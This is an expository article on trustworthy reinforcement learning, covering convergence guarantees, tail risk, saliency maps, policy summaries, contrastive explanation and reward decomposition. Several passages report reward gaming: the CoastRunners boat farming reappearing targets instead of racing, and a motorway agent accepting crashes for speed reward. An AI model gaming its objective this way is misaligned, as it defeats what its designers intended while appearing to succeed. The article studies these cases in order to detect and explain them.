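# Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning: Explanation, Visualisation, Distillation and Formal Verification

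## Why is a policy learned by reinforcement hard to trust?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. It then receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. Over many steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Much of the method's appeal is that the designer has to write the reward but need not know in detail what good behaviour looks like. RL agents have beaten the best human players at Go and controlled plasma in fusion reactors. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents successes of this kind alongside first-hand accounts of agents that learned to score well without doing the task.

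Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, which comes with no readable explanation of its choices and no guarantee about them. Researchers in trustworthy RL try to supply one or both. Some explain or visualise what a trained agent does. Others use distillation, which copies the agent's behaviour into a simpler policy that a person can read. Still others use computers to prove that the agent stays within stated limits, or block actions that would take it outside them.

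### A corridor with two routes

RL researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish). Designers often give later rewards less weight by using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The same policy can earn different returns on different runs because of chance, so the agent tries to maximise the average, or expected, return. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that knows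 the Q-values of the best possible policy can act optimally just by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

Suppose a robot has to cross a corridor. It earns +10 at the goal, −20 for a fall and −1 for every step. The short route takes a single step, which ends in a fall with probability 0.05 and otherwise at the goal. The long route takes four steps and is safe. Without discounting, the expected returns are:

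- short route: −1 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 7.5
- long route: −4 + 10 = 6

A well-trained agent therefore takes the short route and falls on average once in twenty trips, even though nothing has malfunctioned. With these rewards, the short route earns more on average whenever the chance of a fall is below 0.1. A designer who wanted the robot to take the long route would have to raise the penalty for a fall above 50.

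### What the table guaranteed

For a problem as small as the corridor, the agent can keep its action values in a table, with one entry for each pair of state and action. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, fills in the table from experience. After each step it moves the entry Q(s, a) a little way towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, notes that tabular Q-learning has convergence guarantees under classical assumptions. Roughly, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the corrections shrink at a suitable rate, the table ends up holding the true values.

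But a robot with a camera can encounter more states than any table can hold. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, which calculates the values from the state using weights shared by all states. Correcting the value of one state therefore changes the values of others.

A two-state example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) shows how value estimates can diverge. State A leads to state B, and the true value of both is zero. A network with a single weight w estimates the value of A as w and the value of B as 2w. Suppose the algorithm updates only A. It moves the value of A towards the discounted value of B, which is 2γw, and for any γ above one half this target is further from zero than w is. So w grows, and the target grows with it. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so after a hundred updates w is about 2,200 times its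 starting value. If the values were stored separately in a table, the same updates would be harmless, because the entry for B would stay fixed and the entry for A would settle at 0.9 times that value.

The example combines the three ingredients that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto list in their standard textbook as the causes of divergence: function approximation (the shared weight), bootstrapping (correcting one estimate using another) and off-policy learning (updating states in different proportions than the policy would visit them). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 1997 that Q-values can diverge when off-policy learning is combined with nonlinear approximators such as neural networks. Even linear approximation can make Q-learning unstable, and *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still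 describes the theory as incomplete.

This may be less of a problem in practice than in theory. The known examples of divergence tend to be contrived, and deep Q-networks, the neural version of Q-learning, keep training stable much of the time with techniques such as replaying stored experience and calculating the targets from a copy of the network that is updated only occasionally. An agent trained without the guarantee may still have learned well, but nobody can infer this from the algorithm alone.

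Ann Nowé, a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has used this loss as the starting point of two talks. In *Aspects of trustworthy Reinforcement Learning* (2023), she observed that the traditional convergence guarantees no longer hold for deep RL, while policies now express more complex behaviour. In *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning* (2024), she described a trade-off between the old representations, which guaranteed convergence but severely limited what RL could do, and deep RL, which allows richer behaviour but is less transparent.

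Restoring the convergence guarantee would not be enough to ensure safety. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) describes such guarantees as valuable but insufficient for safety-critical applications. In the corridor, for example, tabular Q-learning is guaranteed to converge, but it converges to the route with the falls. The guarantee is that the learned policy will maximise expected return under the given reward, and a policy can do that and still be unsafe.

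### Three reasons for distrust

A reward may fail to express what its designer wanted. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, a 2016 blog post, describes a well-known case in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean progress in the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappear. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Dharna and colleagues conclude that one cannot judge a reward apart from its environment. The same scoring rule would probably have done no harm if the targets had been elsewhere or if there had been no lagoon.

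Anyone who watches the boat for a minute can see that something is wrong. When a fault is less visible, the natural next step is to read the policy itself, but a neural network is hard to read. The table for the corridor takes a few seconds to read, since it holds 7.5 for the short route and 6 for the long one. A network may have millions of weights, and each can affect the output in a great many states, so there is no single entry to look up and correct. This sharing of weights across states also undid convergence, but designers cannot simply do without it, because it lets the network act sensibly in states it has never met. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) gives the need to inspect a policy before deployment as a main reason why deep RL is not yet mature enough for driving or medicine.

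A good average can hide failures. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studied agents that incur a cost whenever they do something undesirable, such as entering a hazard, and that must keep the total cost of an episode within a limit of 25. Most methods apply this limit to the average across episodes. An agent that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten has an average cost of 10, well within the limit, even though one episode in ten reaches four times the limit.

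Real agents behave in much this way. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained agent for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten most costly. On one navigation task, agents trained with constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm designed to keep the average cost within a limit, had a mean cost of 19, but their worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. These agents also performed the task poorly, with a return of 2.9. Agents from three rival algorithms reached about 25, but their average cost exceeded the limit. None of the combinations they report, across five algorithms and three navigation tasks, kept the average cost of the worst tenth within the limit.

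Testing will reveal a cost of 139 in one episode out of ten if somebody looks for it, but it may miss much rarer failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To be confident that a failure rate is below ε, a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes, and in practice somewhat more. At a failure rate of ε, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one takes about 3/ε episodes. For the humanoid, that is about 330,000 episodes, more than it was trained on. Even in the corridor, someone who watches twenty trips has a 36 percent chance of seeing no fall.

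Testers can find failures faster than by sampling at random. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent and used it to pick starting positions that looked dangerous. In the median case, this found a fall within 33 episodes. The method depends on the earlier versions failing in ways related to the final one, and finding no failures does not prove that none exist. A high return does not prove safety either. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) could not verify any of their near-perfect pole-balancing policies as safe for 200 steps.

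Maximising an average also means taking risks that people often decline. Dharna and colleagues describe Diplodocus, an agent that Meta built for a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation. Playing Germany, it opened with fleets, which are of little use in defence, so its game depended on France not attacking. The results were very good. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who faced the agent, suspects that he could raise his own average by copying the opening, but he won't, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game that he would otherwise have done well in. The corridor robot, like Diplodocus, takes the risk, choosing an average of 7.5 with an occasional fall over a certain 6.

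### Reading, explaining and proving

Glanois and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean a property of the policy itself. An interpretable policy has a form that a person can read, such as a small decision tree. Its size matters as much as its type, since a tree with thousands of branches is no easier to follow than a neural network. Such a policy would help a developer see what rule the agent has learned and correct it.

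A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained policy that a separate method produces after training. It is mostly for the operator, who works alongside the agent and wants to know why it took an odd action at a particular moment. Because the explanation is separate from the policy, it can describe the policy incorrectly. An interpretable policy avoids this particular error because people can read the policy that the agent runs.

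Formal assurance is a mathematical proof that the policy meets a specification, a precise statement of what the agent must or must not do. Whoever certifies the agent wants to know whether it can ever do something forbidden, or how likely it is to do so, and test runs alone cannot rule this out. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe a difficulty peculiar to RL. A policy's actions help determine which states it meets next, so small errors can build up, and a policy that passes a check at every step may still end in an accident many steps later. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents a method for building a safety case, in which a verification team may use tests, formal proof or both. According to the paper, formal proof will most likely require a simplified model of the problem.

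These terms describe what people can find out about an agent. Some researchers instead divide the subject by the properties they want an agent to have. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides it into robustness against disturbances, safety from disastrous outcomes, and generalisation to unfamiliar environments. The two divisions are compatible, since any of those properties could appear in a specification.

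In the corridor example, a person can have one kind of knowledge about the policy without the others. The policy "take the short route" is easy to read, but a reader can't learn from it how often the robot falls. An operator who is told that the short route is worth 7.5 and the long one 6 has a correct explanation of the choice, but may still find the choice unacceptable. A proof can establish that the chance of a fall is exactly 0.05 if the corridor is as described, but whether the robot is certified depends on how many falls the certifier tolerates. It passes if the limit is one fall in ten trips and fails if the limit is zero.

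## What can heat maps and recordings show about an agent?

A developer can explain the corridor robot's choice with two numbers, but an agent that plays a video game from the screen computes every action from thousands of pixels. The developer may first want to know which pixels affected the action. A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect the agent's output, usually as coloured patches over the screen. Each map covers a single moment of play. People can watch recordings to get an idea of the whole policy, but someone has to pick a few minutes out of many hours.

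*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers partly by whether they explain one action, one sequence of actions or the whole policy. Saliency maps explain single actions, while selected recordings mostly explain the whole policy. Researchers developed the basic versions of both between about 2016 and 2020, largely on Atari games, and have since tested and extended them.

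### From gradients to blurred patches

The earliest maps used gradients. For an output f, such as the value of an action, they coloured each pixel xᵢ according to ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which f changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. The gradient is fast to calculate and has an exact meaning, but the pictures are often hard to interpret. A likely reason, given by Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, is that changing an image along the gradient tends to produce an image unlike any real game screen.

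They used a perturbation instead, meaning a deliberate change to the image. Their agents had one output that scores the possible actions (the actor) and another that estimates the expected return (the critic). The method blurs a small round patch of the current frame, runs the network again and measures how far the outputs have moved. If u is the list of action scores before the blur and u′ the list after it, the saliency of the patch for the actor is

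½‖u − u′‖²,

half the sum of the squared changes. For the critic it is ½(V − V′)², where V and V′ are the two estimates of the return. Doing this at every fifth pixel of an 80 × 80 screen takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame, and interpolation fills in the rest. Covering the patch with a grey square would be simpler, but a square adds edges and a colour that were not there before. A blurred ball in the game of Pong is still a ball, only in a less certain position.

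The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But the maps suggested that, as the ball approached, the agent's output depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because this opponent is fully predictable. That explanation is plausible, and a match against a different opponent would test it.

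### Only what matters for this move

A formula that adds up changes over all actions will also mark things that are unrelated to the action taken. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position much worse whatever move it makes, so older methods mark the queen as highly salient. They also mark a black pawn whose removal would merely make a different bishop move more attractive.

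Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), filters out such effects in two steps. It first turns the action values into shares that add up to one, using the softmax function:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

where â is the chosen action. The drop in this share after the perturbation, Δp, measures how far the change hurts â compared with the alternatives. The second step looks at the other actions alone. SARFA computes their shares among themselves before and after the perturbation, measures the difference D with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far two distributions differ) and sets K = 1/(1 + D). K is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and falls towards 0 as they shift. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low when either is low.

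Suppose that three moves have values of 2, 1 and 0, so that the agent picks the first. Three possible perturbations then score as follows:

| Effect of removing a piece | New values | Δp | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every move loses 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen move loses 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Only the second move gains 2 | 2, 3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The white queen, in the first row, drops out entirely. The filter lowers the pawn's score, in the last row, less than one might expect, from the 0.58 it would have been with K left at 1. SARFA thus removes changes that affect all moves equally, but it may only reduce the weight of changes to a rival move. Even so, its maps matched the pieces that chess experts had marked as important better than the older maps did, and they helped club players solve puzzles.

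### Dividing the credit among features

Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter, if any one of them is enough to produce the same action. Imagine a car that turns right at a junction if the road sign has an arrow pointing right or gives the distance as 10 miles, and otherwise picks a direction at random. If the sign shows both, the car still turns right when either one is hidden, so a method that hides one feature at a time would find that neither matters.

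Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants, deal with this by considering every order in which the features could become known. With neither feature, the car turns right with probability 0.5. If the arrow comes first, it raises the probability to 1 and the distance adds nothing. If the distance comes first, the credits are the other way round. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets 0.25, and together they account for the whole rise of 0.5. In general the Shapley value of feature i is the average, over all orders, of

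v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C),

where C is the set of features known before i and v is the quantity to explain. Shapley proved that no other division meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, features with equal effects get equal credit, features without any effect get none, and credits for combined quantities combine in the same way.

In RL, one might want to divide several quantities. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) applied the method to an agent's performance as well as its policy. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish the probability of an action, the expected return, and a prediction of the return. They call the framework SVERL and use the car to show that the three can have different explanations. Each turn gives a reward of −1, and reaching the destination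 gives +10. The car meets two signs, "right, 10 miles" and then "left, 2 miles".

At the first junction, both features get credit for the right turn but none for the return, because the left turn leads to the destination by a route of equal length and the expected return is 8 either way. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The expected return is 9 if the car reads the sign and 4 if it guesses, so the two features share a credit of 5 equally. Credit for predictions of the return is different again. An observer who doesn't know which junction the car has reached would predict 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Reading the sign at the first junction lowers the prediction to 8, so each feature gets −0.25, though neither affected the return.

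All these numbers depend on what the car is assumed to do when a feature is missing. SVERL normally averages the policy over the states the agent visits that match the known features. Suppose a car follows the arrows and ignores distances. On this route "10 miles" always appears with a right arrow, so the distance alone predicts the turn, and SVERL gives it half the credit. The alternative is to fill in the missing feature independently of the known one. The distance then gets no credit, which seems right, but the calculation requires the car's behaviour at signs that don't exist, such as "right, 2 miles". Beechey and colleagues prefer the first method because behaviour in impossible states is hard to interpret. A reader who doesn't know which method was used could easily take the credit for distance to mean that the car uses it.

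The other obstacle is the amount of computation, because n features form 2ⁿ sets, more than a million for 20 features, and each set needs an average over states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate what the agent would do with any set of features hidden, and a second to output the Shapley values directly. They prove that the method recovers the exact values if the networks are expressive enough and training finds the best possible fit. Training rarely finds that fit in practice, so the accuracy of the explanation depends on how well both networks have learned.

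### Moving the tunnel

Many researchers claimed more than their saliency maps supported. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment. Some could not have been tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

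Atrey and colleagues rewrote such claims in a testable form: a certain thing is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They then changed the state of the game itself, using versions of Atari games that let an experimenter move any object, and computed new maps from the altered screens, which were proper game screens rather than blurred ones.

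An experiment with Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, suggests that what the agent had learned was tied to particular places on the screen. Strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and the tunnel lights up on saliency maps. A popular claim is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright spot should move with the wall when someone shifts it sideways. Instead, saliency at the tunnel weakened as the wall moved left and grew stronger as it moved right, and the original pattern did not return when the researchers also moved the ball and paddle.

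The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. To test whether the agent used the score to guide its route, the researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned fewer points, by differing amounts and mostly because it died early, but saliency at the score changed over time in nearly the same way as before. The score did influence the agent, as the map indicated, but its brightness on the map did not show whether changing it would be harmless or fatal.

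The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, which would suggest that the agent has learned to spot danger. Across 1,000 recorded frames, the researchers found little sign of this. One of the five enemies showed a weak correlation between distance and saliency (−0.275), which was very unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers moved the enemies directly, the correlation shrank to −0.028.

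These are three claims about one type of agent in two games. Changing the region around the original tunnel did change the network's output, as the maps indicated, but the inference that the agent therefore had the concept of a tunnel failed. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) cites this work when reporting that saliency is viewed as insufficient for explaining RL.

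### Are the maps at least right about the pixels?

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) checked this for five methods on four Atari games, with 1,000 states from each. The first check replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal. The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues changed relatively little when the output layer was random, even though that layer most directly influences the decision. The map became much more sensitive once the formula measured only the chosen action, so the cause was the formula and not the blur. This supports the argument behind SARFA.

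The second check started from a completely obscured screen and uncovered about 1.2 percent of the pixels at a time, the most salient first. If the map is right, the network's output for the original action should recover quickly. No method did well throughout. SARFA was best at finding pixels that favour the chosen action over the others. Plain occlusion, which covers patches with a solid colour, was best at finding pixels that affect the value of the situation as a whole. These include the displayed score, which SARFA never highlighted in the maps that Huber and colleagues looked at.

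The results also depended on how they obscured the screen. When they used black, the best methods clearly beat a random map. When they used random noise, a random map scored higher than every method in two of the four games on the test for the chosen action. Changing the colour or noise that the methods themselves used mostly fixed this problem, but the changed versions did no better than chance when the test used black. A saliency map thus shows how the agent reacts to the particular kind of damage to its input that the map's maker chose.

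### What the maps are good for

The best argument for saliency maps is that they have revealed faults people would otherwise have missed. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert player and added a row of pixels at the top of the screen as a hint showing the expert's next move. Control agents saw random pixels there. Both groups reached at least human scores in all three games, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The maps distinguished them at once by showing that the output of the agents given hints depended on those pixels. Among 31 students who watched videos of one agent of each kind, the share who judged the control agent more robust rose from 35 to 58 percent when the videos included the maps.

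In that test the researchers had planted the fault and knew where to look, but their work on Ms. Pac-Man was closer to real debugging. Several partly trained agents played badly, and the maps suggested that they tracked the corridors and ignored the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward function, where they found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. That finding didn't depend on the maps being right about the agents, since anyone can read the reward function. Atrey and colleagues also recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses, which then need to be tested separately.

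Maps can also help show how an agent changes during training. Greydanus and colleagues saved copies of their agents every ten million frames and compared the maps. Half-trained agents in Space Invaders seemed to fire upwards without aiming, and their output depended on the shield above their ship. Later copies picked out individual targets. In a survey, Saulières puts visual analysis in its own category, which includes interactive displays and pictures of the internal states of deep Q-networks.

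The same group tried to find out when an agent relies on memory. Their networks carried a list of numbers from one frame to the next, and the researchers shrank these numbers by 1 percent to measure how much the next action depended on them. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball hit the paddle. The researchers call this result preliminary because the agent may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The test also does not show what the memory contains. Finding that out requires looking at the features inside the network.

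### Choosing which moments to show

A policy summary is a small set of clips. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines it as k stretches of play, each l steps long, with k small enough for a person to watch them all. The best-known way to choose them is HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018. It gives every recorded state an importance,

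I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the gap between the agent's best and worst action values, and shows clips around the states with the largest gaps. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also skips states that resemble those already chosen. There are other criteria. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes an approach that picks examples from which a learner could work out the agent's reward, and *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares several kinds of noteworthy moment in clips of about five seconds.

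HIGHLIGHTS picks states with a large gap, where the choice of action matters a lot, so it leaves out routine behaviour. Suppose the corridor robot wanders on open floor before it sets off. Each step in the wrong direction lowers its return by 2, one for the step and one for the way back, whereas a step over an edge lowers it by 20. The clips will show the robot behaving sensibly near edges but will leave out the wandering. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability can produce similar summaries if they act alike in the important states.

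The gap is also calculated from the agent's own values. If an agent has not learned that ghosts are dangerous, it will give similar values to fleeing and to being caught. The moment may then not count as important, even though it is the kind a developer most needs to see.

Extreme states can also be a poor sample of an agent's play. Huber and colleagues needed ten states to represent 1,000 when they tuned their saliency methods. States chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV represented the 1,000 well only if the algorithm required them to be very different from one another. With a weak diversity requirement, they did worse than states picked at random.

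Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, replace the clips with text. A program describes every observation and action of 50 episodes in words, and a large language model summarises the result. Because the model receives whole episodes, its summary can include routine behaviour. One agent successfully crossed a grid of moving obstacles in all 500 test episodes, but the summary also described how the agent sometimes made needless turns or detours where obstacles stood close together. A language model can invent patterns, though, and it cannot mention anything that the descriptions omit. Six experts wrote summaries for comparison, and Admoni and colleagues report that the model's summaries agreed substantially with these and contained no significant inventions. The descriptions came from hand-written rules for simple grid worlds, and similar rules for camera images would be much harder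 to write.

### Searching the recordings

In all of these methods the designer decides what is worth seeing, whereas *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the user decide. The user picks from menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. On a simulated motorway, for example, a user might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4 and at some point is no longer behind another car. The system translates the query into temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, and searches a library of recordings for matches. The motorway menus allow 30,000 different queries.

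Searching for specific clips suits someone who already has a suspicion about the agent. In the game Frogger, where a frog has to cross a busy road, the agent sometimes hopped backwards for no apparent reason. A user can ask for clips where it hops backwards even though the road ahead is clear, look for what the clips have in common, and refine the query. In a debugging task, people who searched this way did better than people who saw a fixed summary.

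Engineers use the same family of logics to prove properties of systems, but a search of recordings proves nothing about what the agent might do outside them. If the search finds no collision, then the library contains none, but like any set of test runs, the library can easily miss a failure as rare as the humanoid's fall.

A condition in an ASQ-IT query is also either true or false, but some faults are a matter of degree. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give the example of a music service that answers one request in ten with "The Final Countdown". No single choice of the song is wrong, so neither an explanation of one action nor a clip would show the problem. They propose to define a behaviour as a number computed from the policy, here the average probability of playing that song over a fixed sample of requests. One can then ask why the number is high and calculate how it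 would change with each weight in the network. They outline how existing methods, including the one based on Shapley values, could explain such a number, but they have not built an explanation method themselves. Someone also has to choose the sample, and a habit that appears only in other requests would not change the number.

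## Why did the agent choose this action and not another?

When an agent surprises people, they usually want to know why it took that action instead of the one they expected. An answer to this question is called a contrastive explanation. The action the agent took is the fact, and the alternative the person has in mind is the foil. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation in robotics, cites several studies in which people's questions about plans took this form.

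The foil determines what counts as a good answer. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a barn that caught fire when the buildings nearby didn't. A lit cigarette in a pile of hay is a better explanation than oxygen, because all the buildings had oxygen but only the barn had the cigarette. In the corridor, the goal explains why the robot took the short route instead of staying where it was. The question of why it didn't take the long route needs a different answer, because both routes lead to the goal.

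### From single actions to habits

People can ask "why" about more than single actions. Rachum and colleagues combined three surveys and sorted the papers by five targets of explanation. The questions below apply these targets to the corridor robot.

| Target | Example question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the robot take the short route on this trip? | 105 |
| Trajectory | Which steps of this trip decided how it ended? | 11 |
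| Policy | How does the robot choose its actions in general? | 192 |
| Objective | What is the robot optimising? | 3 |
| Learning | How did training lead it to prefer the short route? | 17 |

A recurring habit, like that of the music service that plays one song too often, fits none of these well. An account of the whole policy would cover too much. A warehouse robot that drives too fast towards people may stack boxes perfectly well, and an account of its stacking would only get in the way. The number by which Rachum and colleagues measure such a habit, written m(π) for a policy π, can also express a contrastive question. If π(a | o) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it observes o, then

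m(π) = π(a₁ | o) − π(a₂ | o)

measures how strongly it prefers a₁ to a₂, and "why a₁ and not a₂?" becomes "why is m(π) high?"

The main example is a car on a simulated motorway. At each step, a collision subtracts 1 from the reward, while speed adds up to 0.4 and keeping right adds up to 0.1. The researchers picked six situations in which the agent had steered or accelerated into a crash two steps later, and defined m as the average probability that it would make the same move again. Over the first four million steps of training, the agent learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. Then it learned to speed up and crashed more often, because the extra speed added more reward than the crashes took away.

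Rachum and colleagues suggest that if a developer could measure an agent's habit as a number, they could calculate which training experiences strengthened it, or look for the smallest change to the policy that would weaken it. They warn that a measure can miss the habit it is meant to detect. For example, if it records how often a car pulls out to overtake at a distance of 20 metres, a car that always pulls out at 10 metres will score close to zero.

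### What each action was expected to earn

The motorway agent's crashes have a simple explanation in terms of reward: speed paid more than crashes cost. Reward decomposition produces explanations of this kind for single choices. Before training, the designer splits the reward into named parts,

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a),

and the agent learns a separate action value Q_c for each part c. The parts add up to the usual action value, Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a), and the agent still picks the action with the highest total. For the sum to hold, every part has to assume the same future actions. If the value for falls assumed that the robot would always take the safest next step, while the value for time assumed the quickest, they would describe two different robots.

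In the corridor, the reward has three natural parts:

| Part of the reward | Short route | Long route | Short minus long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 9.5 | 10 | −0.5 |
| Falls | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Time | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Total | 7.5 | 6 | +1.5 |

The short route is slightly worse for reaching the goal and worse for falls. Its whole advantage comes from the time it saves.

Such a table becomes hard to read when it has many parts. One remedy in the survey by Saulières is the minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. In the corridor, the disadvantages add up to 1.5 and the saved time is worth 3, so "it saves time" is sufficient. This explanation is short and correct, but an operator who hears only that won't learn that the robot accepted a risk of falling to save time.

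Participants in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* were better at judging what an agent preferred when they could see the parts. The parts can also be used to predict how an agent would act under other rewards, provided its later behaviour would stay the same. The robot makes no further choices after picking a route, so if the penalty for a fall were 60 instead of 20, the short route would be worth 9.5 − 3 − 1 = 5.5, and the robot should take the long one. In most tasks, new rewards would also change what the agent does later, while the old values are based on the old behaviour. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026), which splits the value of players' actions into parts such as shots and loss of possession, therefore treats changing the weights of these parts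 only as a sensitivity analysis.

The parts are also only estimates. Suppose the real chance of a fall is 0.15, but the robot has learned values that correspond to 0.05. The table would look the same and would still correctly explain the robot's choice, but the short route would actually be worth only 4.5. A developer can find the error by comparing the table with real trips, where falls would subtract an average of 3 per trip rather than 1. With only a single total, the developer could tell that something was wrong, but not that the error was in the estimate for falls.

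Some rewards have no parts to separate, such as a single point for winning a game. For these cases, *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) trains the agent to predict human-chosen features of the future and calculates its action values from those predictions. The agent's preference for one action over another can then be explained by comparing the predictions for each. Because the agent uses these predictions to choose, the explanation is less likely to be made up afterwards, though the predictions may still be wrong.

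### When the rewards would arrive

Two actions can have similar values and lead to very different futures. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, describe a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up has a value of 3.26 and flying down 3.52. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces each value with a list of the discounted rewards that the agent expects at each coming step:

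- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Each list adds up to the old value. Both routes yield 4 points before discounting, so the drone flies down only because the coins come sooner on that route. For the corridor, the same method gives 7.5 in one step for the short route and −1, −1, −1, 9 for the long one.

To learn such lists, the network needs one output for each of the next N steps and one more for everything after that. Training works much as in Q-learning. The target for the first entry is the reward the agent has just received. The targets for the later entries come from the next state's list, discounted and shifted one place later, with the last two entries added together.

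Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games in this way. With lists of 25 steps, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. Training ran about 10 percent slower. The method therefore seems to do little harm to scores or training speed, but it explains only the retrained agent. Someone who has to explain an agent already in use would need to replace it with the retrained one or show that the two act the same way, which similar scores don't establish.

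In these games the agents trained on rewards of at most one point, so the expected reward at each step is also the agent's estimated probability of scoring then. In Space Invaders, a 40-step forecast had peaks every eight or nine steps, roughly as often as the agent can hit an alien. The near peaks were sharp, and the distant ones spread over several steps. Forecasts for different actions can also be compared to answer contrastive questions. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers compared firing with doing nothing. The forecast peaked earlier for firing, but after the peaks the two forecasts were nearly the same. The agent apparently predicted that waiting would only delay the reward slightly.

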